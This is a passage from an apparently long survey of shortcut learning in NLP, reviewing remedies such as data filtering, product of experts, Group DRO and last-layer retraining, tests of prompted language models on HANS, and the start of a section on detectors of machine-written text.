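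3. They measured how strongly various features predicted each label, using the z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues. The features included words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the guesses of a hypothesis-only classifier.
4. They built a new dataset batch by batch, rejecting any pair with a feature that was already among the most skewed towards its label. They recalculated the skews as the dataset grew.

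The first generator had learned SNLI's biases so well that the final filter rejected about 85% of its output. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it further on the examples that passed and penalised it for producing the features that had caused the rejections.

Training BERT on a filtered mixture of original and generated pairs instead of MNLI, with the model and loss unchanged, raised accuracy on HANS from 54.4% to 67.7%. Accuracy on the matched MNLI test set fell from 84.1% to 83.4%. Keeping all of MNLI and adding only filtered generated pairs raised HANS accuracy less, to 62.6%, but raised MNLI accuracy to 85.1%. The added pairs also improved the larger RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS, from 75.7% to 78.7%.

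These results are good evidence that the training data cause much of the failure on HANS. They do not isolate the effect of filtering, because the new datasets were nearly twice as large as MNLI. The RoBERTa check in the second step may also have made the method less effective. A classifier trained on MNLI has learned some of that dataset's shortcuts, so it probably discarded some correct pairs that contradicted them.

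### Counterfactually augmented data

People can edit existing examples instead of generating new ones. Counterfactually augmented data combines original examples with minimally edited copies that have a different label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the premise describes a lady beside her two children, who are eating a pizza. The premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise.

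All the other words in the hypothesis now occur once with each label, so a simple word-counting classifier would give weight only to "eating" and "drinking". The method is attractive because it removes spurious cues without anyone having to name them, but it also removes useful evidence. The classifier would ignore "two", so it would miss the error in "The three children near the lady are eating something". Joshi and He prove that, in a simplified linear model, editing too few of the useful features can be worse than adding no edited examples.

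They found the same problem in real data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 1,400 examples with one type of edit and tested it on several types. The first row is for the same number of ordinary SNLI examples (accuracy in %):

| Training data | Test: word replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number or quantity changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
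| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Joshi and He found that training on examples edited by insertion helped with insertions but lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14 points. When they included more types of edit without increasing the number of examples, accuracy on MNLI rose.

They also found that the edited NLI data strengthened two familiar cues, word overlap and negation. Crowdworkers have habits when they edit sentences, just as they do when they write them. If they often turn entailment into contradiction by inserting "not", for example, a model trained on the edits will learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction.

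This may help explain why edited data have a mixed record. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that adding edited pairs improved generalisation no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less robust on challenge examples. In sentiment classification, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a language model to make looser edits, and training on these gave better results than training on crowdworkers' minimal edits in most out-of-distribution tests. Training on the crowdworkers' edits still gave better results on tests that people had written in the same way.

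### Product of experts

Another approach changes the loss and leaves the data alone. In a product of experts, researchers first train a bias-only model that predicts the label from a cue, then freeze it. They multiply its probabilities by those of the main model, rescale the products to sum to 1, and train the main model to make this combined prediction correct. At test time, they use the main model alone.

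Suppose there are two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The bias-only model sees high overlap and gives entailment a probability of 0.9, while the main model gives it 0.6. The combined probability of entailment is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.54/0.58 ≈ 0.93

With cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the main model's score for the correct label is 1 minus the predicted probability of that label. This determines how strongly the example changes the model:

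| Correct label | Gradient in standard training | Gradient in product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment (the cue is right) | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Non-entailment (the cue is wrong) | 0.60 | 0.93 |

The exception has 1.5 times the influence of the ordinary example in standard training and 13.5 times in a product of experts.

If a cue for entailment is right 90% of the time and there is no other evidence, standard training leads the main model to give entailment a probability of 0.9. In a product of experts, training instead brings the combined prediction to 0.9. The bias-only model already gives 0.9, so the main model settles at 0.5, which means it has learned to ignore the cue. If the bias-only model is overconfident and gives 0.99, the main model has to give about 0.08 to bring the combined prediction back to 0.9, so it learns to answer against the cue.

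Early versions of the method needed a bias-only model designed for a known cue, such as one that read only the hypothesis. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) replaced it with a "weak learner", a version of BERT with 4 million weights instead of 110 million. They expected a model this small to learn mostly shortcuts. After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 67%. In 43% of the 1,000 training examples it got wrong with high confidence, the hypothesis was negated and the model predicted contradiction. In another 43%, word overlap was high and it predicted entailment.

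Sanh and colleagues then used the weak learner to train standard BERT. The last row is for a loss that adds some standard cross-entropy to the product-of-experts loss. The scores are averages over six runs (in %), and the last column averages the two before it:

| Training | MNLI | HANS: entailed | HANS: not entailed | HANS: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
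| Product of experts | 81.4 | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| Both losses | 83.3 | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |

The average rose, but the 30-point gain on non-entailed pairs came with a 17-point loss on entailed ones. Some of the improvement was therefore due to answering "entailment" less often.

The effect was greater with a larger weak learner. When the weak learner had 41 million weights, the main model scored 97% on the non-entailed HANS pairs but 3% on the entailed ones and 28% on MNLI. It had learned to answer against the cue, as with the overconfident bias-only model. A weak learner of that size classifies many examples correctly from valid evidence, and training then does little to teach the main model to use that evidence.

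Sanh and colleagues also put a digit before each hypothesis as a cue that usually encoded the label. When the digit matched the label in at least 60% of training examples, product of experts was more robust than standard training. As that share approached 100%, both methods failed. Product of experts depends on the weak learner's mistakes, and there were almost none left.

### Targeting the worst group

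Standard training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect small groups. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) divides the training examples into groups, such as entailed pairs with and without negation, and minimises the loss of the group that is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ)

Here L_g is the average loss in group g. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this made no difference by itself in large networks. These networks can fit every training example, so the loss is close to zero in every group and errors appear only on new data. Penalising large weights more heavily than usual, or stopping training early, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one NLI task and two image tasks. The result fits the account of memorised exceptions, since both measures make memorising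 harder.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, as Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) note in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, and it can still overfit small groups. *Just Train Twice* (2021) needs group labels only for a small validation set, if at all. It trains one model in the standard way, finds the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model with more weight on them. Like Sanh and colleagues' method, it assumes that the examples a model gets wrong are mostly exceptions to shortcuts. Some will instead be mislabelled or difficult, and those will get more weight too.

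### Retraining the last layer

A network might fail because it never learned the intended feature, or because it learned it but gives it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this with pictures of landbirds and waterbirds, 95% of them on the matching background. A network with standard training scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%, close to the 94.7% of one trained on balanced backgrounds. Even a network trained only on birds with matching backgrounds rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks could recognise the birds but often gave more weight to the background.

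Kirichenko and colleagues freeze the network and retrain only its final layer, on a small set of examples in which the cue and the label are unrelated. This is just logistic regression on features the network already computes, but it matched or beat the best methods of the time on standard benchmarks.

Retraining the final layer cannot supply a feature that the network lacks. In one experiment, each image had an easy handwritten digit in its top half, and the label depended on a harder image in the bottom half. The digit always agreed with the label in training, and the networks scored 0% on images where the two disagreed. When the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, a retrained final layer predicted the label with high accuracy. When it was a photo of a car or truck, the retrained layer did not predict the label well unless the training data had included some images where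 the digit and label disagreed.

### Comparing the remedies on text

In August 2026, *UNMASK* compared several of these methods on two tasks. For the methods that need to know the cues, it used those that its own pipeline had found. The CivilComments dataset contains online comments labelled for toxicity, and the measure is accuracy on the worst of 16 groups, defined by the label and by which of eight identities the comment mentions. The scores are averages over three runs (in %):

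| Method | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | No gain | No gain | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| Fine-tuning all layers on the same balanced data | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 58.2 | 72.5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
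| Product of experts, with extra weight on rare combinations of cue and label | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |

The best method on HANS was one of the weaker ones on CivilComments, while last-layer retraining was weak on HANS and strong on CivilComments. It scored 71.8% with BERT on CivilComments, similar to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had published using groups labelled by hand. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test Just Train Twice on CivilComments because BERT got only about 3% of the training examples wrong, too few for the method to learn from.

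BERT's features appear to separate toxic from harmless comments well already, so a new final layer can stop identity words from overriding them. In NLI, where the cues are spread across three labels, a new final layer was not enough. Retraining the final layer reduced the average effect of removing the cues by 62%. But BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell by 3.4 points and its HANS score did not improve, which suggests that a model can depend less on a cue without having anything better to use instead.

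BERT's features may still contain the grammar that HANS requires. Ravuru and Srivastava took their balanced examples from the training data, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues had found that held-out data work much better. A network may already have memorised the exceptions in its training data, so its features for those examples are a poor guide to new ones.

The starting score on HANS is also low compared with the 62.4% that standard BERT averaged in Sanh and colleagues' experiments, possibly because of shorter training. The settings listed in *UNMASK* amount to about 1,900 updates of BERT's weights, while Sanh and colleagues used about 37,000. Longer training is known to improve HANS scores, so some of the gains in the table might have been smaller with a better-trained baseline.

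Ravuru and Srivastava write that accuracy on entailed HANS pairs stayed above 97% for all the methods in this table, but their other figures imply about 95% for BERT with product of experts and 85% with Just Train Twice. As in Sanh and colleagues' results, lower accuracy on entailed pairs offset part of the improvement on non-entailed ones.

Removing a cue from the model's representation was more damaging. The pipeline paper tested a method that erases the directions in BERT's activations that correspond to the cues, and accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. Erasing the directions for words such as "superb" and "terrible" from a film-review classifier lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. Those directions presumably overlap with the directions for other sentiment words.

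### Interpolated learning

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, dilute cues during training instead of erasing them. A small version of BERT first sorts the training examples into a majority that it labels correctly and a minority that it gets wrong. The main model then processes each majority example xᵢ together with a random minority example xⱼ that has the same label, and mixes their representations:

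z = (1 − λ) f(xᵢ) + λ f(xⱼ)

Here f(x) is the model's representation of example x, and λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The model predicts the label from z. For example, z might mix two entailed pairs, one with high word overlap and one with little. The mixture contains a weaker overlap signal, but the correct answer is still entailment.

Korakakis and colleagues compared this with earlier methods on BERT, averaging over five runs. The last column shows how easily a probe can recover word overlap from the model's representations. It is based on minimum description length, and higher values mean that the cue is easier to extract. The other columns are accuracy in %:

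| Method | MNLI | HANS | CivilComments: average | CivilComments: minority group | Extractability of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.9 | 62.4 | 85.2 | 63.5 | 2.9 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 69.5 | 3.1 |
| Product of experts | 83.8 | 69.7 | 83.8 | 69.6 | 3.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.1 | 71.8 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 3.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 84.4 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 69.8 | 3.0 |
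| Interpolated learning | 84.6 | 75.6 | 84.7 | 73.9 | 2.7 |

Interpolated learning had the best HANS and minority-group scores and lost very little average accuracy. It also raised the HANS score of T5-3B, a model with about 3 billion weights, from 78.9% to 84.5%. Training took five hours, compared with four for standard training and eight for Just Train Twice.

In the same paper, mislabelling 5% of the training data reportedly lowered standard training's score on MNLI from 84.9% to 41.8%. This is hard to believe, because so few wrong labels should do far less damage. The main comparisons don't depend on this experiment, but it is a reason to want a replication.

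Last-layer retraining raised the HANS score by ten points in this study but did not raise it in *UNMASK*. If the gain is real, BERT's features must contain some grammatical information that its original final layer did not use. The two studies differ in their baselines and probably in their balanced data, so it is unclear how much of the failure on HANS is due to the final layer.

### Cues that remain

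Gains on HANS vary greatly between runs. With product of experts, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs was 37%, 51% and 75% in *UNMASK*'s three runs. Last-layer retraining with the settings Kirichenko and colleagues recommended gave MNLI scores of 52%, 72% and 80%. RoBERTa was stable with those settings, so the problem may be specific to BERT's features. Such differences between runs can be as large as those between methods.

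A model can also score better while still representing the cue. By Korakakis and colleagues' measure, product of experts and Just Train Twice made word overlap easier to extract than standard training did. The two methods have identical figures for all three cues tested, so one set may be a copying error, but other methods also showed increases, though smaller ones. Interpolated learning's 2.7 is within the margin of error of standard training's 2.9. A model that still represents overlap may not be misled by it, since the BERT model that Bhaskar and colleagues analysed also used its overlap detectors to recognise exceptions.

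Cues that nobody has identified are harder to deal with. On CivilComments, ranking single words by their association with toxicity turned up insults but none of the eight identities. The *UNMASK* pipeline found cues that covered six of the eight but missed "male" and "female". Methods that learn from a model's mistakes don't require a list of cues, but the training data must include examples the model gets wrong. If a cue predicts the correct label in every training example, reweighting those examples can't separate it from the task, and someone has to collect data in which it fails.

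## Tests of language models that are prompted, not fine-tuned

Another way to keep a model from learning a dataset's cues is not to train it on the dataset. People usually give a large language model a task by describing it in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, without changing the model's weights. In-context learning means learning from the examples in a prompt.

There is good reason to expect prompted models to rely less on a dataset's spurious correlations than fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning on MNLI gives a model nearly 400,000 labelled pairs, enough to teach it many weak correlations between words and labels. Eight examples in a prompt are too few to reveal most of these correlations, and a prompt with no examples reveals none.

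A prompted model may still have learned spurious cues during earlier training. Its pretraining text may contain the benchmark, and instruction tuning, which trains models to carry out requests, can include NLI datasets. Later training can add other cues, as when Shuieh and colleagues trained models on questions whose correct answer was usually "no answer". The examples in a prompt may also share a pattern unrelated to the task. Some cues can even come from general knowledge of English, since anyone who knows the language might expect "not" to go with contradiction more often than with entailment.

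### Prompted and fine-tuned models in 2023

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Mind the instructions*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on NLI, recognising paraphrases and answering questions about a passage. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on each task, and prompted LLaMA and its instruction-tuned version Alpaca (7 to 65 billion parameters) with a few labelled examples. Each task had an ordinary dataset, such as MNLI, and harder ones designed to lack its cues, such as HANS.

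The prompted models lost a smaller share of their above-chance performance on the harder datasets than RoBERTa did, and Alpaca lost a slightly smaller share than LLaMA. But the prompted models were less accurate overall. When Weber and colleagues took the labelled examples from the harder datasets instead, RoBERTa's performance changed a lot, while that of the prompted models changed very little.

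The prompted models evidently learned few cues from their examples. They could still have used shortcuts learned in pretraining, since these would have affected both versions of the prompt equally and so would not have shown up in the comparison.

Newer and larger fine-tuned models remain vulnerable to spurious correlations. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B to diagnose invented patients. Some case descriptions included a suggested diagnosis, which was right 70% of the time in training. The model scored 65.8% on test cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one. A model without this fine-tuning might also defer to such suggestions, so the training may not explain the whole drop.

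### HANS scores by label

Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, gave ten models eight MNLI examples each and tested them on 600 HANS pairs, half of them entailed. In a second version of the prompt, the examples included step-by-step reasoning, and the models had to write out their own reasoning before answering. These are the results for seven of the models (accuracy in %):

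| Model | Entailed | Not entailed | Entailed, with reasoning | Not entailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (code-davinci-002) | 92 | 81 | 97 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 97 | 70 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 97 | 64 | 97 | 58 |
| PaLM | 98 | 60 | 99 | 55 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 39 | 100 | 46 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 94 | 68 | 98 | 51 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 89 | 69 | 68 | 79 |

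These models were much better on non-entailed pairs than the fine-tuned BERT in *UNMASK*, which scored below 10% on all three kinds. But most still classified too many hypotheses as entailed. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did worse than PaLM on the non-entailed pairs. This may be because its instruction tuning included NLI datasets, but Mueller and colleagues did not test that explanation.

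Writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy on non-entailed pairs for eight of the ten models. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, came to the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They assembled a set of tests called Shortcut Suite, half of it taken from HANS, and ran eight models with and without three random MNLI examples in the prompt. Averaging their results over the three HANS heuristics gives the following accuracies (in %), with entailed pairs before the slash and non-entailed pairs after it:

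| Model | No examples | Three examples | Three examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4 / 84.5 | 94.0 / 87.5 | 95.1 / 84.7 |
| Gemini-Pro | 82.6 / 64.5 | 95.0 / 53.4 | 85.0 / 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.2 / 60.8 | 93.8 / 23.8 | 86.2 / 50.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 68.8 / 43.1 | 99.8 / 2.8 | 75.0 / 52.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.5 / 82.0 | 76.6 / 63.5 | 84.7 / 43.0 |

Reasoning helped GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA2-Chat-70B a great deal on non-entailed pairs when the prompt had examples, but it hurt Gemini-Pro and Mistral-7B. Neither paper supports a general rule about whether reasoning helps.

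GPT-4's accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 64% in one study and 87.5% in the other, although both put MNLI examples in the prompt. Differences in wording could explain much of the gap. Weber and colleagues found that question wording affected LLaMA's and Alpaca's accuracy more than any other choice they examined.

Shortcut Suite also adds irrelevant text to MNLI pairs. GPT-4, given no examples in the prompt, scored 85.6% on ordinary pairs but 54.3% when Yuan and colleagues added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. They attribute such drops to the negation. However, one of the phrases was "and history never change", which is not a tautology, so "neutral" would be a reasonable answer to some pairs labelled as entailment.

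Newer models do better on HANS as a whole. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight SNLI examples in the prompt for the NLI tests and eight pairs of Quora questions for the paraphrase tests. They also tried a longer prompt for HANS that led the model to give reasons for every possible label before choosing one. Accuracy is in %:

| Model | SNLI | HANS | HANS, longer prompt | Quora | PAWS |
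|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 88 | 89 | 84 | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90 | 87 | 88 | 83 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 73 | 85 | 81 | 58 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 81 | 84 | 81 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 60 | 75 | 82 | 74 | 49 |

GPT-4o scores 19 points lower on PAWS than on Quora. Questions in PAWS can share nearly all their words and still differ in meaning. GPT-4o's high HANS score therefore doesn't mean that it handles word overlap equally well on other datasets. HANS has also been public since 2019, so any of these models could have seen it in pretraining.

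Honda and Oka do not report results for the two HANS labels separately, but a 2025 experiment by Min and colleagues gives some indication of which way GPT-4o errs. GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, whether or not the prompt contained five HANS examples. When they added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the prompt without examples, GPT-4o rejected 1,759 more of the 30,000 hypotheses and its accuracy rose to 87%. At least some of its original mistakes must therefore have been hypotheses it wrongly accepted. The same outlines lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 91% to 75%, so they mostly made it more likely to reject hypotheses.

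The newest model in these HANS tests is Gemini 2.0 Flash, from early 2025, so the scores can't be used to predict how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### Prompt examples that fit two rules

In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, adding three ordinary MNLI examples to the prompt cut LLaMA2-Chat-70B's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 43.1% to 2.8%. With the same kind of prompt, the model scored 57.8% on MNLI pairs, where a constant answer would have scored 33%, so it was not simply answering "entailment" every time. ChatGLM3-6B may have been, since it labeled every HANS hypothesis as entailed and scored only 35.6% on MNLI. Three random examples can easily have an uneven mix of labels. Weber and colleagues balanced the labels in their examples, which may be why their prompted models were so stable.

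Mueller and colleagues designed a cleaner experiment, in which all the examples in the prompt fit two different rules. The task was to turn a statement into a question. One example was "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn", which becomes "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" A model could learn to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, which is the rule of English grammar, or to move whichever auxiliary comes first. The test sentences separated the two rules:

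| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks. |
| Moving the main auxiliary | Haven't my zebras that have admired the newt observed the peacocks? |
| Moving the first auxiliary | Have my zebras that admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks? |

The examples in the prompt fit more than one rule, so which rule a model follows depends on what it learned before it saw the prompt. Eight of the ten models did well on new sentences like those in the prompt, but their accuracy varied widely on sentences where the rules give different answers. Models that were pretrained on a lot of computer code tended to do better. CodeLlama, with 34 billion parameters, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Adding written reasoning to the examples tended to raise accuracy on sentences like those in the prompt, but not on sentences where the rules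 give different answers.

Not all of the wrong answers show that a model had adopted the rule about position. In many of them, the model moved an affirmative verb when the main verb was negated, as in the zebra sentence, so some models may have been following a third rule that also fits the examples.

Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found a related weakness in small networks trained from scratch to classify pictures from examples. The networks became more robust when their training included questions for which the correlation in the examples did not hold.

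### Sentence patterns tied to subject areas

Instruction tuning can create correlations that are harder to see than a repeated word. Instruction datasets often use the same few sentence templates for thousands of items, so a grammatical pattern may come to indicate a subject or a task. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, illustrate this with the question "Where is Paris located?" A model might answer "France" because of what the question means, or because the answer to questions with that structure is usually a country. In their example, a model still answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech.

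To test whether models learn such links, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern but only 40% in a pattern belonging to another kind of fact. The same switch lowered the accuracy of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions by 51 and 41 percentage points. Replacing words in the usual pattern with their opposites hardly changed accuracy, and the largest model still scored 93%.

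These models clearly learned to use the patterns, but it is less clear that they were wrong to do so. Shaib and colleagues deliberately kept the wording vague. The sentence for countries states only that one thing "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" another. It doesn't specify that the answer should be a country, so the pattern was often the best available evidence of which fact to give.

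They then looked for the same effect in models that other developers had trained, using templates from FlanV2, an instruction-tuning collection. Two of its datasets were Sentiment140, which contains tweets labelled by sentiment, and e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with explanations. For each item, they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it and as unfamiliar if it did not. They then replaced words in the templates with synonyms and tested the model again (accuracy in %):

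| Model | Sentiment140: familiar | Sentiment140: unfamiliar | e-SNLI: familiar | e-SNLI: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 85 | 48 | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 44 | 53 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 36 | 44 | 21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 33 | 33 | 84 | 81 |

Most of these gaps are large, but the method would produce a gap in any model that is sensitive to wording. A template that worked once will probably work again with a synonym swapped in, whatever made it work the first time. The samples may also have been tiny. GPT-4o-mini's scores on familiar sentiment templates under four kinds of rewording were 100%, 50%, 25% and 88%, all multiples of one eighth to the nearest percent.

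Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test any reasoning models. They also report that adding templates from unrelated tasks could change how often a model refused harmful requests, so the effect, if real, matters for safety as well as accuracy.

### Deleting and shuffling words

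A prompted model may also benefit from cues in the test questions. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with eight large language models by deleting every word of one class, such as nouns or verbs, from some versions of the questions and shuffling the words in others. Without nouns, the pair "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" becomes "Two are running through a" and "The are sitting on a". People in earlier studies had found many such pairs difficult or impossible to label.

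A damaged question can push a model towards giving one answer nearly every time. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI pairs. Where a model provided a score for each possible answer, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore subtracted that answer's average score over all the questions before picking the highest. They then calculated how much of the model's above-chance performance survived:

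R = 100 × (accuracy on damaged pairs − chance) / (accuracy on intact pairs − chance)

After the correction, OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on intact MNLI pairs and about 73.3% without nouns. Chance is 33.3%, so the model kept 40.0 of its 57.5 points above chance, which makes R 70%. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the correction raised R from 22% to 49%.

They compared MNLI with Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose annotators wrote hypotheses to fool strong models. They also made 368 new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 wrote most of the hypotheses. These two models followed MNLI's instructions and examples for 168 pairs. For another 148, their instructions ruled out known cues such as negation in contradictions. The remaining 52 pairs came from successive versions of Wikipedia articles. Volunteers checked the labels.

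The table shows uncorrected accuracy on intact pairs and R after the removal of nouns (both in %):

| Model | MNLI, intact | ANLI, intact | R: MNLI | R: ANLI | R: new, MNLI style | R: new, without cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 75.2 | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 61.6 | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 51.4 | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 55.6 | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
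| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 71.4 | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 57.7 | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 63.6 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 77.9 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Fine-tuned RoBERTa models showed the same contrast, with 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. When the words were shuffled, six of the language models showed a similar gap, keeping 32–52% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 2–26% on ANLI.

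The evidence is mostly against memorisation as an explanation, although MNLI is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public pretraining data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact 13-word matches. They found matches for 21% of MNLI's premises but for over 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds, which come from Wikipedia. They then compared results on pairs with matched premises to results on the other pairs, across four models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. Only 7 of the 80 differences were statistically significant, and these went in both directions; chance alone would produce about four.

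If cues in the hypotheses are responsible, damage that leaves those cues in place should do less harm to pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve. Qwen3.8 and both OLMo models showed this pattern on MNLI. When nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the solvable pairs than on the others. The advantage reversed when all words except nouns and verbs were removed, including "not" and "never". But GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable pairs when nouns were removed, and Mistral Large 3 showed no difference.

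The new pairs give clearer results. With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their performance on the pairs in MNLI's style than on the pairs without cues. When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more on the pairs without cues. Some of the differences are small, and the models all answered the same few hundred questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The two sets also differ in other ways, such as the length of the hypotheses. Memorisation cannot explain the pattern, though, because the sentences were written after the models were trained.

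The models scored 93–98% on the intact versions of the new pairs without known cues, so their success on damaged pairs does not show that they fail to understand intact sentences. A model can draw the right inference from a complete pair and still guess well from fragments, just as a person might guess "contradiction" from "running" and "sitting".

Robustness does not always come from cues, either. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested five of the models on yes/no biomedical questions from the BioASQ benchmark after removing the passages that contained the evidence. The models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. A simple classifier could not predict the answers from the questions' wording, so the models probably used biology they had learned in training.

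Grok 4.7 was the only one of the eight models to reason before answering, and the only one whose R was nearly as high on ANLI as on MNLI. It answered just 400 questions per task and provided no answer scores to correct, so the result may not hold for other reasoning models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested no Claude or Gemini model, and GPT-4o was the newest OpenAI model whose answers they measured.

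## Audits of detectors of machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text is a classifier with two labels, human and machine. The people who build its training data need no annotators, because they know where each text came from. Annotators' habits therefore can't cause spurious correlations, but the way the texts are collected can. Human texts usually come from websites and archives, while machine texts come straight from a language model, so any difference in how the two are collected can predict the label.

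### Two families of detectors

A fine-tuned detector is a pretrained model, such as RoBERTa, that developers have fine-tuned on human and machine texts. A zero-shot detector skips this training. It runs a text through an existing language model and computes a score from the probabilities that the model gives to the words. The simplest such score is perplexity. For a text of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

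Low perplexity means that text is predictable. Language models mostly produce probable words, so their text tends to have low perplexity. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) used GPT-2 to score answers to the same questions and found a median perplexity of 11 for ChatGPT and 44 for people.

Newer scores account for some texts being easier to predict than others, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Fast-DetectGPT compares the probability of a text's words under a language model with the probability of alternative words sampled from the model's predictions. Binoculars compares a text's perplexity with a measure of how improbable one language model's predictions for the same text are under another model.

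Research on spurious correlations seems to favour zero-shot detectors over fine-tuned ones. A fine-tuned detector may learn the topic, generator or formatting of its training set, while a zero-shot detector uses a probability score and has no labelled training set to overfit.

Early results partly supported this reasoning. *M4* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2023) collected human and machine texts from several domains. When trained and tested on the same domain, a fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 100% on ChatGPT's versions of arXiv abstracts and 99.7% on its Wikipedia articles. But when trained on Wikipedia articles by an older OpenAI model and tested on that model's Reddit answers, it did little better than guessing. A simple classifier that used word probabilities was often less accurate within a domain but among the best across domains. ELECTRA, another fine-tuned model, scored 87.9% on the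 Reddit test that RoBERTa failed, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the failure.

### A cue in the line breaks

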